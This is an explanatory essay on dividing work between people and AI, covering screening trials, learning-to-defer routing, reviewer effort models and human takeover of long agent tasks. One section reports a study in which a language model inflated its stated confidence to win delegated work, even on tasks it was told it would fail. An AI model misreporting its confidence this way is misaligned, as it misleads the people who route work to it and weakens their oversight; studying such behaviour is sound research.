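# Adaptive delegation between people and AI: when it works, and how the division of labour should change as AI becomes more accurate

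## The choice between AI, human and human review

Adaptive delegation divides work between people and an AI system one case at a time. For each case, a coordinator (a manager, an organisation or a piece of software) chooses whether the AI acts alone, a person acts alone, or a person checks the AI's output before it takes effect. The coordinator revises how it makes this choice as the performance of either side changes. Insurance claims, moderation queues, code changes and medical scans could all be divided this way. The main difficulty is that people change their behaviour in response to the AI. If the AI seldom errs, reviewers find few mistakes and have less reason to keep checking carefully.

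Breast screening is a good running example because health services are trying several divisions of labour between people and AI at once. In some European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the human labour even though the vast majority of examinations are negative.

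Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a different split. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, their AI sorted scans by risk and labelled the low-risk ones normal without a radiologist reading them, while two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. The trial included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. The same scans also went through ordinary double reading, according to the abstract on cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, so the researchers could compare the two strategies.

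Other programmes have at least one person review every case but vary the number of reviewers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. A British trial that began inviting women in November 2026 is testing whether one specialist, instead of the current two, is enough for most images. It will cover nearly 700,000 women, and NHS England promises in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that a specialist will still see every scan.

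These designs draw on three modes:

- **AI alone:** the AI's output takes effect with nobody checking it, as with the low-risk scans in the Elías-Cabot trial.
- **Human alone:** a person does the case without the AI, as in ordinary double reading (where it takes two).
- **Review:** the AI produces an output and a person checks it before it takes effect.

Screening fits the third description a little loosely, because a radiologist who reads a scan with the AI's marks on it also looks at the image and forms a judgement, which is more than approving or rejecting a label. But it shares the essential feature that the AI's output comes first and the person decides how much to scrutinise it.

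### Where the question comes from

In 1951, long before modern AI, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed six things people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. People's strengths included improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, and machines' included speed, strength and routine work. Taken literally, the list assigns each function to the person or machine, whichever performs it better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) documents that the list was still widely used 60 years later.

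Its critics made two objections that bear on adaptive delegation. The engineer William Rouse asked in 1994 why a task should belong only to a person or only to a machine when either could often do it acceptably. This idea led to dynamic allocation, in which the division of labour can change during the work. Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further, arguing that people and computers have no fixed strengths, because a new machine changes what the people around it do well and badly, often in ways its designers did not expect.

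If Dekker and Woods are right, measuring the person alone and the machine alone will not tell a coordinator how the two will perform together. De Winter and Dodou reply, fairly, that theories built on this insight rarely specify what to automate. They also show that the 1951 report was subtler than its list. It described four arrangements, ranging from fully automatic control to human control with mechanical help. One was automatic control under human monitoring, and the report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could watch a complex machine and take over if it broke down.

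Between 2018 and 2020, machine learning researchers developed programs that could learn how to allocate work between people and AI. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describe models that learn whether to make a prediction or hand the case to a person. This approach, called learning to defer, supplies the explicit answer about allocation that Fitts's critics lacked. However, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, observe that such methods typically treat human accuracy as fixed and human effort as determined outside the model.

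People probably adjust their effort when they work with a capable AI. In examples from Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a driver with a capable assistance system may get lazy about checking the mirrors, and a hiring manager with a good screening tool may look less hard for outstanding candidates. *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, includes this response in a model of task allocation. A central coordinator assigns each task to the AI, the human or a review process, and the human's effort adapts to the AI's accuracy. The paper uses an equilibrium framework from game theory to work out when adaptive delegation produces effective cooperation under those conditions. Answering the same question here first requires some definitions.

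### The quantities involved

Seven quantities describe the trade-off for a single case.

| Symbol | Meaning | In breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| ε | AI error rate: the share of cases the AI gets wrong (its accuracy is 1 − ε) | Scans the AI labels wrongly |
| e | Reviewer's effort, from 0 (accepts everything) to 1 (checks fully) | How closely the radiologist looks |
| q(e) | Probability that the reviewer catches an AI error at effort e | Chance of spotting a cancer the AI missed |
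| c(e) | Cost to the reviewer of effort e | Time and concentration |
| L | Loss from an uncaught error, one that passes review and takes effect | Harm from a delayed diagnosis |
| λ | Share of that loss the reviewer bears | Blame, legal exposure, conscience |
| F | Fixed cost of sending a case to review | Queueing the scan and opening the record |

The shapes of q(e) and c(e) matter as much as their size. Huang and colleagues assume that a reviewer who makes no effort catches no errors, and that each further unit of effort catches fewer than the one before. One formula they use is q(e) = 1 − exp(−αe), where α measures how good the reviewer is at finding errors. With α = 2, half effort catches 63% of errors and full effort catches 86%, so the second half of the effort adds only 23 percentage points. They also assume that the cost, c(e), rises faster as effort increases. A quick look finds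 the obvious mistakes, but a thorough check may mean redoing the calculation or phoning a colleague.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats q(e), the success rate of the review path, as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption. That seems right, since having a qualified reviewer isn't enough to justify treating q(e) as a constant near one. Nearly everything that follows depends on people's success rate at the effort they really make, which may be well below their success rate in a test.

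The share λ simplifies the incentives. Huang and colleagues give the worker and the institution separate gains from success and losses from failure. In their illustrative settings, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so λ is about 0.54. For a radiologist the share is presumably much smaller, since the patient bears most of the harm. But λ can also be high where the reviewer had little chance of preventing the error. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes this using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails. Raising λ does not by itself give reviewers the time or information they need to check the AI's work.

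With these symbols the expected cost of each mode is short to write down:

- AI alone costs εL.
- Review costs F + c(e) + ε(1 − q(e))L.
- Human alone costs H, which stands for the person's time plus the expected loss from the person's own errors.

Total cost over a whole stream of cases is the loss from uncaught errors plus the cost of human time and effort. The reviewer's λ is not part of this total because it only determines who bears a given loss, but it does affect how much effort the reviewer decides to put into checking.

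The formulas omit the chance that a reviewer wrongly overturns a correct output, which in screening means calling back a healthy woman. They also leave out the work of redoing a task after an error and the chance of failing at it, both of which Huang and colleagues include. Finally, the formulas treat cases as separate, which is reasonable for mammograms but much less so for an AI agent whose later actions build on its earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this situation: the harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions nobody reviews, because errors spread. Its treatment of the reviewer is simpler, though, because each review has a fixed price and the reviewer doesn't choose how much effort to make.

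### Effective and stable arrangements

An arrangement is *effective* if its total cost is lower than both the cost of giving every case to the AI and the cost of giving every case to people. The related term *complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, used this test, comparing a joint arrangement with both the AI alone and manual work. The comparison with the better of the two matters because a weak AI plus a strong radiologist will nearly always beat the weak AI alone, and that result doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy the AI.

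Researchers often measure complementarity by accuracy alone, but effectiveness also depends on how much human time is used. A screening programme that finds the same number of cancers as double reading, with half the reading, shows no complementarity in accuracy but may still be effective. An arrangement can also be effective without review. If the AI is better on one sort of case and people are better on another, assigning each case to whichever is better at it can be enough.

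Stability is a separate property. The coordinator chooses where cases go, and the reviewer chooses how hard to check. Their choices form an equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium is *stable* if behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance, such as a week of unusual carelessness or a batch of odd cases.

An arrangement can have one property without the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an uncaught error costs 1,000 and the AI errs on 4% of cases, so that AI alone costs 40 per case. Human alone costs 35. Sending a case to review costs 3, and a full check costs the reviewer 12 and catches 90% of errors. For simplicity, the reviewer either checks fully or not at all. Review with full checking then costs 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 per case, where the 4 is the expected cost of missed errors. This is well below the cost of either alternative,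 so on paper the arrangement is effective.

Whether a reviewer has reason to check depends on how much of the loss they bear. In this example, a full check costs the reviewer 12 and prevents an expected loss of 36. A reviewer who bears half the loss saves 18 by checking, so checking is worthwhile. One who bears a fifth saves only 7.20 and does better by accepting everything. Review without checking costs 3 + 40 = 43 per case, which is 3 more than having no reviewer. This is consistent with the Straits Times column's warning that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than having none.

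A coordinator who noticed that the reviewer was not checking would stop using review and give the cases to people, at 35. With λ still at a fifth, neither side then gains by changing alone, because the coordinator will not go back to a reviewer who does not check, and the reviewer has no reason to start. That outcome is stable but not effective, because 35 is no better than people do by themselves. The arrangement at 19 was feasible and would have left the two sides better off in total. It fails because the reviewer does the checking but receives only a fifth of what it saves.

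### Accuracy on average and on the cases that matter

So far ε has been a single number, which is badly misleading for some purposes. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* is a retrospective study of screening at Østfold Hospital in Norway between 2008 and 2018. Its 129,385 examinations included 739 cancers detected by screening and 208 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. These 947 cancers amount to 0.73% of examinations, so a program that labelled every examination normal would have missed all of them and still been right 99.3% of the time.

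The average hides differences in how much harm errors do. Calling back a healthy woman causes worry and a further appointment, while missing a tumour may be fatal. To minimise total loss, a coordinator has to weight each error by its own L, and in a stream like this one the rare cases account for most of the total.

The coordinator also needs to know where the AI's errors fall. If the AI alone handles the scans it calls low-risk, that decision should depend on how many of those scans contain cancer, not on how well the AI reads the others. An AI's average accuracy could improve because it got better at cases that radiologists were going to read anyway. Ye and Lyu (2026) argue more generally, in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, that the value of AI in business prediction tasks depends both on the model's accuracy and on directing human oversight to where it matters most.

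To decide which cases need oversight, a coordinator needs some signal about each one, usually the AI's own confidence. Confidence is *calibrated* when the stated probability matches how often the AI is right. For example, a calibrated AI correctly labels about 98 of every 100 scans to which it assigns 98% confidence. Without calibration, a rule such as "let the AI act alone above 98%" lets through an unknown number of errors.

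Calibration is not sufficient, though. The program that labels every Østfold scan normal could attach 99.3% confidence to each label and be calibrated on that sample. But a coordinator could not use the same confidence for every scan to choose which ones a radiologist should see.

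## How a routing rule decides who handles a case

A routing rule assigns each case using what the coordinator can see before anyone has worked on it. The rule is easiest to derive by assuming that people work equally carefully however good the AI is. Reviewers do change their effort, but the assumption gives a baseline.

### The deferral rule

Write x for what the coordinator knows about a case, ε(x) for the AI's chance of getting such a case wrong, h(x) for the person's chance of getting it wrong, and T for the cost of the person's time. If an error costs L, the AI's expected loss is ε(x)L, while giving the case to the person costs h(x)L + T. The coordinator should send the case to the person when

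ε(x)L > h(x)L + T, or equivalently ε(x) > h(x) + T/L.

The second form shows that the AI can be the right choice even when it is less accurate than the person, as long as the gap in accuracy is smaller than T/L.

In the earlier invented example, an error cost 1,000 and having a person handle the case alone cost 35. Suppose the 35 consists of 15 for the person's time and 20 for a 2% chance of error. The person should then get the case when the AI's chance of error exceeds 3.5%, which is the person's 2% chance of error plus 1.5%, the time cost divided by the cost of an error (T/L). If an error cost only 100, T/L would be 15% and the threshold would rise to 17%.

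The AI in that example errs on 4% of cases, so a coordinator who knows only the average will send everything to people. But suppose the coordinator can tell easy cases from hard ones. The AI errs on 1% of the easy cases, which make up two thirds of the total, and on 10% of the hard ones, so its average is still 4%. The coordinator then sends the easy cases to the AI at a cost of 10 each and the hard ones to people at 35 each. The average cost is about 18, roughly half the cost of sending every case to people.

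Review fits into the same comparison. With the earlier figures (3 to send a case to review, 12 for a full check that catches 90% of errors), review costs 15 + 100ε(x). AI alone is cheapest when the AI's chance of error is below about 1.7%, review is cheapest between there and 20%, and human alone is cheapest above 20%. Reviewing the hard cases costs 25 each and lowers the average cost per case to 15, provided the reviewer checks them fully.

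Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when time is left out of the rule, the best router defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's most probable answer. They trace the idea to work by Chow in 1970, in which handing over a case carries a constant penalty c and the program answers only if it is at least 1 − c confident, or 96.5% when c is 3.5%. A constant penalty does not account for cases that are hard for the person too. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a consultation fee to the prediction error and lets the router choose among several experts, human or machine, whose fees can vary from case to case.

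### Estimating both sides from data

Nobody knows ε(x) or h(x) in advance, so learning-to-defer methods estimate them from past cases. Each case includes the information available, the correct answer and the person's answer. In a hospital, these might be a scan, the eventual diagnosis and what the radiologist wrote at the time.

In one approach, the developer first trains a classifier to predict the correct answer, then a second model to predict whether the person will be right. For each new case, the router compares the classifier's confidence in its answer with the second model's confidence that the person will be right. It gives the case to the classifier if the first is higher and to the person if the second is higher.

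Joint training produces the classifier and the router together. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer, so a program that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output meaning "ask the person". The training loss on one example is

−log p(y) − 1[m = y] · log p(defer),

where y is the correct answer, m is the person's answer, p is the probability that the program gives to an output, and 1[m = y] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes the program towards deferral only on examples that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough program, minimising this loss leads to the same decisions as the deferral rule.

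Joint training can do better because a limited AI doesn't have to use its capacity on cases that the person will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of an AI that can only separate classes with a straight line. There are two groups of cases, and the person classifies the larger one perfectly. An AI trained alone looks for the line with the fewest errors across both groups and may fit neither. An AI trained with the router can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one. In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, joint training beat staged training by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the training ignored the examples that the person got right. At the other settings, the two methods tied.

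Joint training's advantage over staged training also shrinks with more training data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who knew five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70% accuracy and staged training reached 62%. With all 50,000 images, the difference averaged about one percentage point across experts of different ability.

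*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) puts bounds on the gap. It measures the richness of a family of classifiers or routers by its VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d for the classifiers and r for the routers, the worst-case gap lies between 1/(d + 1) and r/d for the best choice of families with those dimensions. A very flexible AI therefore loses little by being trained alone. It may still need a router, since the person may know things that the AI doesn't, such as the patient's medical history.

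Staged training can even outperform joint training when human answers are scarce. A hospital may have a huge archive of scans with known diagnoses but only a few hundred readings by a newly hired radiologist. Staged training can train the classifier on the whole archive, whereas joint training can use only the scans the radiologist has read. Charusaie and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. They also propose showing the radiologist the scans on which candidate models of her mistakes give different predictions. In theory this greatly reduces the number of readings needed, but the proof assumes that one of the candidate models predicts her mistakes perfectly.

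Most organisations that use a large language model can't retrain it around their staff, so they have to train a router for a fixed AI. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns its router while in operation. The system receives human answers only for the cases it defers to people, and only after a delay. A router that stops sending one sort of case to people therefore also stops learning how well they handle it. This is a bigger problem if people's performance changes, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies.

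### When routing gains anything

Sending a case to a person helps if the AI would have been wrong and the person is right. It does harm if the AI would have been right and the person is wrong. When all errors cost the same, the net gain over AI alone, in errors avoided per case, is

(share sent where only the person is right) − (share sent where only the AI is right) − (T/L) × (share sent).

So the gain can't exceed the share of all cases on which the AI fails and the person succeeds.

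A small example shows when routing produces a gain. An insurer has 100 typed claims and 100 handwritten ones. The AI gets 2 of the typed claims and 18 of the handwritten ones wrong. The router can use only whether a claim is typed or handwritten.

| The person's errors | Typed | Handwritten | Fewest errors with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite strengths to the AI | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| The same claims as the AI | 2 | 18 | 20 |
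| Different claims, but the same rates | 2 | 18 | 20 |

In the first row, the AI takes the typed claims and the person takes the handwritten ones, and errors fall from 20 to 4. When the person and the AI fail on the same claims, every assignment produces 20 errors. Routing then leaves the insurer worse off than using the AI alone, because it must also pay for the person's time.

In the last row, the person and the AI never fail on the same claim, so a perfect router would make no errors. But knowing that a claim is handwritten doesn't help to predict which of the two will fail on it. A router can therefore take advantage of their different errors only if it has a signal that predicts who will make them.

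The deferral rule usually relies on the AI's confidence, which must be calibrated. If an AI's stated confidence is consistently too high, the coordinator can correct it by replacing each stated level with the accuracy observed at that level in past cases.

Even a successful router can distribute errors unfairly. Mozannar and Sontag tested routing on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language, with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier alone had a rate of wrongly flagged tweets that was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for the moderator but 45 points under staged routing.

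### Tests on varied questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested confidence-based routing on questions about specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. They recruited more than 420 people online and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI's answer was the most common of 20 attempts, and the human answer was a majority vote. The researchers used 40% of the questions to calibrate human and AI confidence and choose thresholds, then tested the routing on the other 952.

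The best routing scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for people alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.4 points between routing and the AI alone, so the result is compatible with no gain.

Two of the conditions for a gain were only weakly met. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items these were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, although human and AI mistakes differed most usefully there. People noticed social manipulation and familiar patterns of fraud, while the AI caught technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

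Xu and colleagues also examined the 122 questions on which the AI was least confident. People scored 28.4% on these, against 37.7% for the AI, so the AI's low confidence is not by itself a good reason to hand a question to a person. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their score to 38.3%, but the improvement came mainly on questions the AI had already answered correctly.

The participants were not specialists. Experts might have produced a much larger gain on the scientific questions, though a stronger AI would tend to reduce that gain. At the least, the study gives a reason not to assume that a large pool of human knowledge will be useful just because it differs from the AI's.

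### Routing parts of a case

A coordinator can also split a case and send only some of it to a person. Xu and colleagues had the AI break each question into subtasks and pass on to a person those where its confidence was below 0.8. This helped with questions about long texts but failed completely on deception. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI would create subtasks about gardening but none about whether the other party was being deceptive.

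Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, fixed the parts in advance. They divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of its evidence. An AI scores all ten, a person judges a few, and a statistical model combines the two to predict the average score that reviewers gave the paper. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is proportional to

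(effect on the final score)² × (variance in the human judgement that the AI's scores don't predict).

If an AI marks every paper two points too high on clarity, the model can subtract the two points, so the error is no reason to ask a human about clarity. Human judgement is worth asking for where it varies in ways the AI doesn't predict and where that variation affects the result.

The data came from 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Combining GPT-5-mini's scores with human judgements on three aspects gave an average prediction error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. The error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects and no AI, and about 0.70 with the AI's scores alone. Results with two other AI models were similar.

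This is the basis for saying that 20 to 30% of the human input can nearly match a full review, but the percentage is a share of aspects, not of hours. A reviewer has to read the paper whether the form has three questions or ten, and Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved. The study also collected no new reviews. A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and these were then used to predict the scores in those same reviews. When the researchers instead used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still recovered 89 to 94% of the improvement available from adding all ten.

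The best rule was also a fixed one. It chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, and adaptive rules, which varied the choice from paper to paper, did slightly worse. The best rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it, which left almost no variation to learn from. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations reserve such aspects for people, whatever the formula suggests.

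### Choosing which advice to give

When a person makes every final decision, the coordinator can instead choose which AI advises them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people ignore advice when they feel confident and follow it with some probability when they are unsure. That probability falls each time the AI contradicts them on a case where they feel confident. An AI trained only to help where people are weak may contradict them so often elsewhere that they ignore it when they need it.

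One proposed method trains two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The team's accuracy comes within a given margin of what it would be if the system could measure the person's confidence directly, provided that both models' confidence is accurate to within that same margin and two further conditions hold about where each model is more confident.

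A test of the two-model system used images of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The people in the test were simulations based on a pilot study, and they were programmed to follow the assumed rule about trust. They were right 65.1% of the time alone, 69.1% with ordinary AI advice and 75.1% with the two-model system.

The two-model system scored 82.6% on its own. The team failed the test of complementarity because the AI would have done better without the person. The method is useful where law or policy requires a human decision, but these figures are not a reason to require one.

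### Passing control back and forth on long tasks

An AI agent may work on a software project for hours, and a person can take over and hand back control several times. One error can then lead to another. For example, an agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead it to a worse diagnosis.

Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a manager program to assign control in simulated driving. It can change the driver only when the car breaks a set limit, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles, and even then it may keep the same one. This keeps handovers rare, but the manager acts only after something has gone wrong.

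Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model risk that builds up and fades. Their controller observes four things:

- the time elapsed;
- the quality of the project so far;
- whether the AI is working alone or a person is in charge with AI help;
- the record of past incidents, with recent ones counting for more.

In simplified form, incidents occur at the rate

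λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tₖ),

where μ is a background rate, the sum runs over past incidents at times tₖ, and φ is the extra risk that each one adds, which declines with time. This is known as a Hawkes process. The full model has two kinds of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can make the other more likely. Checking by a person reduces φ. The controller decides how hard to check and how urgently to switch, taking account of the person's time, the harm from incidents and a fee for every handover.

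Some evidence suggests that real failures cluster in this way. Yan and colleagues examined 78 coding sessions held out from model fitting and a second set of 9,017 decisions by AI agents. In both, models that included the history of incidents predicted new incidents better than matched models without it. The analysis was exploratory and relied on provisional labels of what counted as an error.

The results about control come entirely from simulation. When the AI started in charge, the person held control 46% of the time at the baseline level of clustering, which is how much risk past incidents add. The person's share was 1% when past incidents added half as much risk as at baseline, and 74% when they added one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below baseline to 25% above it cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

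With a higher handover fee, whoever started in charge kept control for longer. This makes sense because a brief takeover incurs the fee twice, once to take control and once to hand it back, so risk has to rise well past the break-even point before stepping in is worthwhile.

Switching control between the person and the AI worked better than leaving either in charge throughout, but only when the controller used the timing of past incidents. Switching did worse than permanent human control when the controller lacked that information and a person was in charge at the start. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees incidents as soon as they happen. If detection is slow, errors can accumulate before anyone takes over, which may justify longer periods of supervision.

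### When the AI gains from being chosen

Confidence-based routing assumes that the AI's reported confidence is an honest estimate. That assumption may be wrong if the AI's training, or its vendor's business model, rewards it for being given work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that collects a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user can do the task herself with more effort, and she learns about the agent's performance only when she delegates.

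Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent would then exaggerate, because doing so would not damage its reputation.

The researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when it was asked plainly and by 19 points in the game. The difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14.

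The second change does more lasting damage, because a coordinator can correct a consistent exaggeration but can't recover distinctions that the reports no longer contain. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation for a user who took its reports at face value. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated would still suffer 71% of that loss. The coordinator therefore needs some signal that the AI doesn't control, such as the type of case and a record of how similar cases turned out.

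## How reviewers change their effort as AI errs less

The routing rules above are based on a fixed level of care from the reviewer. But a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against the mistakes it prevents will check less as the AI improves. If the AI goes from one error in five outputs to one in a hundred, the same close reading takes just as long but finds a twentieth as many mistakes.

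### The reviewer's choice of effort

The simplest version of this choice assumes that the reviewer catches errors in proportion to effort, so q(e) = e, and that effort costs c(e) = ke²/2. A larger k means that checking is slower or more tiring. The reviewer bears a share λ of the loss L from an uncaught error, so the reviewer's own expected cost per case is

ke²/2 + λLε(1 − e).

A little more effort costs ke per unit and saves λLε per unit. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, which gives

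e = λLε/k, up to a maximum of 1.

Below that maximum, effort e is proportional to the AI error rate ε, so halving ε also halves e. The share of cases that end in an uncaught error is ε(1 − e). As ε falls, the AI makes fewer errors but the reviewer misses a larger fraction of them, so this share can rise or fall.

In an invented example with L = 100, k = 10 and λ = 0.5, effort equals 5ε. Because L is 100, each percentage point of uncaught errors adds 1 to the average loss per case.

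| AI error rate | Effort | Uncaught errors | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 3.75% | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 13.3% | 0.67 | 4.4% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.01 | 0.96 |

As the AI improves, the number of uncaught errors first rises and then falls. It peaks at an AI error rate of k/(2λL), here 10%, where the reviewer makes half the full effort and misses half the errors. The reviewer misses as many errors when the AI errs on 5% of cases as when it errs on 15%.

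Total cost also rises at first, from 5.0 to 6.7 as the error rate falls from 20% to 13.3%. It returns to its starting level of 5.0 only once the error rate has fallen by two thirds, to 6.7%. These totals leave out the fixed cost of sending a case to review.

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 13.3%, the reviewer's own loss falls from 5.0 to 4.4, but the loss to everyone else rises from 0 to 2.2, so the total rises from 5.0 to 6.6.

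Total cost can't rise as the AI improves if the reviewer bears the whole loss. With λ = 1, effort is 10ε, so the reviewer keeps checking fully until the error rate drops below 10%. At 5%, effort is a half and 2.5% of cases end in an uncaught error, compared with none at 10%. Total cost still falls, from 5.0 to 3.75, because the saving in effort outweighs the extra errors. This holds for any numbers, because the reviewer could keep the old effort when the AI improves without raising total cost, and would change it only to lower total cost further.

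The harm therefore comes from splitting the stakes, not from lower effort itself. Spending less time rereading correct outputs is a real saving, but a reviewer with half the stake cuts back too early. An employer could try to correct this through pay, though such schemes are hard to run when errors are rare.

Whether uncaught errors rise also depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose instead that q(e) = 1 − exp(−αe) and that each unit of effort costs the same amount, k. Uncaught errors then stay constant at k/(αλL) as the AI improves, because the reviewer's falling effort exactly offsets the improvement. Once the reviewer stops checking, uncaught errors fall with ε. In general, better AI increases uncaught errors only if the fraction missed grows proportionally faster than the error rate falls. How strongly people respond has to be measured, and in one fact-checking experiment their effort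 fell only slightly.

### When the worker also decides whether to use the AI

In many jobs nobody sends the worker a case to review. The worker decides whether to use the AI at all, and then how carefully to check it. Huang and colleagues model both choices. The worker hands the task to the AI with probability d, checks the output with effort e, and redoes the task by hand after finding an error. If p is the worker's own chance of success, the task succeeds with probability

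(1 − d)p + d[(1 − ε) + εq(e)p].

The first term covers work done by hand. The bracket covers the cases the AI gets right, plus those where the AI is wrong, the worker notices and the second attempt succeeds.

For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with d, the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task in ten is worthwhile, delegating all ten is worth ten times as much. The worker therefore delegates everything or nothing, which leaves three patterns: manual work, delegation with checking, and delegation without checking. A small change in the worker's ability or the AI's accuracy can move the worker abruptly from one pattern to another.

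Workers in the model differ in how much effort the task takes them by hand and in how good they are at finding errors (the α in the detection formula). In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units from this drop, so anyone whose effort by hand exceeds 1.4 units would rather delegate without checking than do the task themselves. The institution has more at stake and loses 2.6 units. It counts only 30% of the worker's effort in its own payoff, so the effort saved is worth at most 1.5 units to it.

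The next table applies these formulas to three workers, first with the original AI and then with one that is right 70% of the time. The two slow workers have a manual cost of 4, and the fast one has a manual cost of 1. The good checker has α = 1, and the two poor checkers have α = 0.1. Each cell shows the chance of success, with the worker's value to the institution in brackets.

| Worker | Without AI | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
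|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, good checker | 75% (6.3) | Delegates and checks: 79% (8.1) | Delegates and checks: 81% (8.8) |
| Slow, poor checker | 75% (6.3) | Delegates unchecked: 65% (4.9) | Delegates unchecked: 70% (6.2) |
| Fast, poor checker | 75% (7.2) | Works by hand: 75% (7.2) | Delegates unchecked: 70% (6.2) |

The good checker gains from both versions of the AI. The slow, poor checker becomes less valuable with either, but loses less with the better one. The fast, poor checker ignores the weaker AI and does well. The better AI is just accurate enough that this worker delegates to it without checking, and the success rate drops by five points. The worker's value then falls below 6.4, the minimum that Huang and colleagues set as acceptable.

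A small improvement in checking ability can also lower the success rate if it leads a worker to start delegating. With the original AI, the fast worker does everything by hand at α = 0.35. At α = 0.36, the same worker delegates every task and checks with about three quarters of full effort, which catches roughly a third of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%. Further gains in checking ability then raise the worker's value above its starting point.

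The jumps apply to one worker at a time, so an organisation with many different workers might see a more gradual shift. Huang and colleagues also show that workers would delegate only part of their work, and the jump would be smoother, if the cost of delegation rose with the share of work handed over. Some workers would still delegate more than is good for the institution.

Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a chest X-ray study, only as an illustration, to show how real data could supply the model's parameters. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone got 14 right. Time per case fell by about a third with the AI. On these figures, the clinician caught only an estimated 9% of the AI's errors. However, that estimate rests on a difference of one case, between the clinician's 15 with the AI and the AI's own 14. It also assumes that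 the clinician chose the best level of effort, which a test of the model would need to establish.

### Saved effort, lapses and misplaced trust

In both models, reviewers know how often the AI errs and respond sensibly. Reviewers may also let errors through because their attention lapses, and catch fewer than their time and effort would normally yield. They may also trust the AI more than it deserves and choose a level of effort that would suit a more accurate AI.

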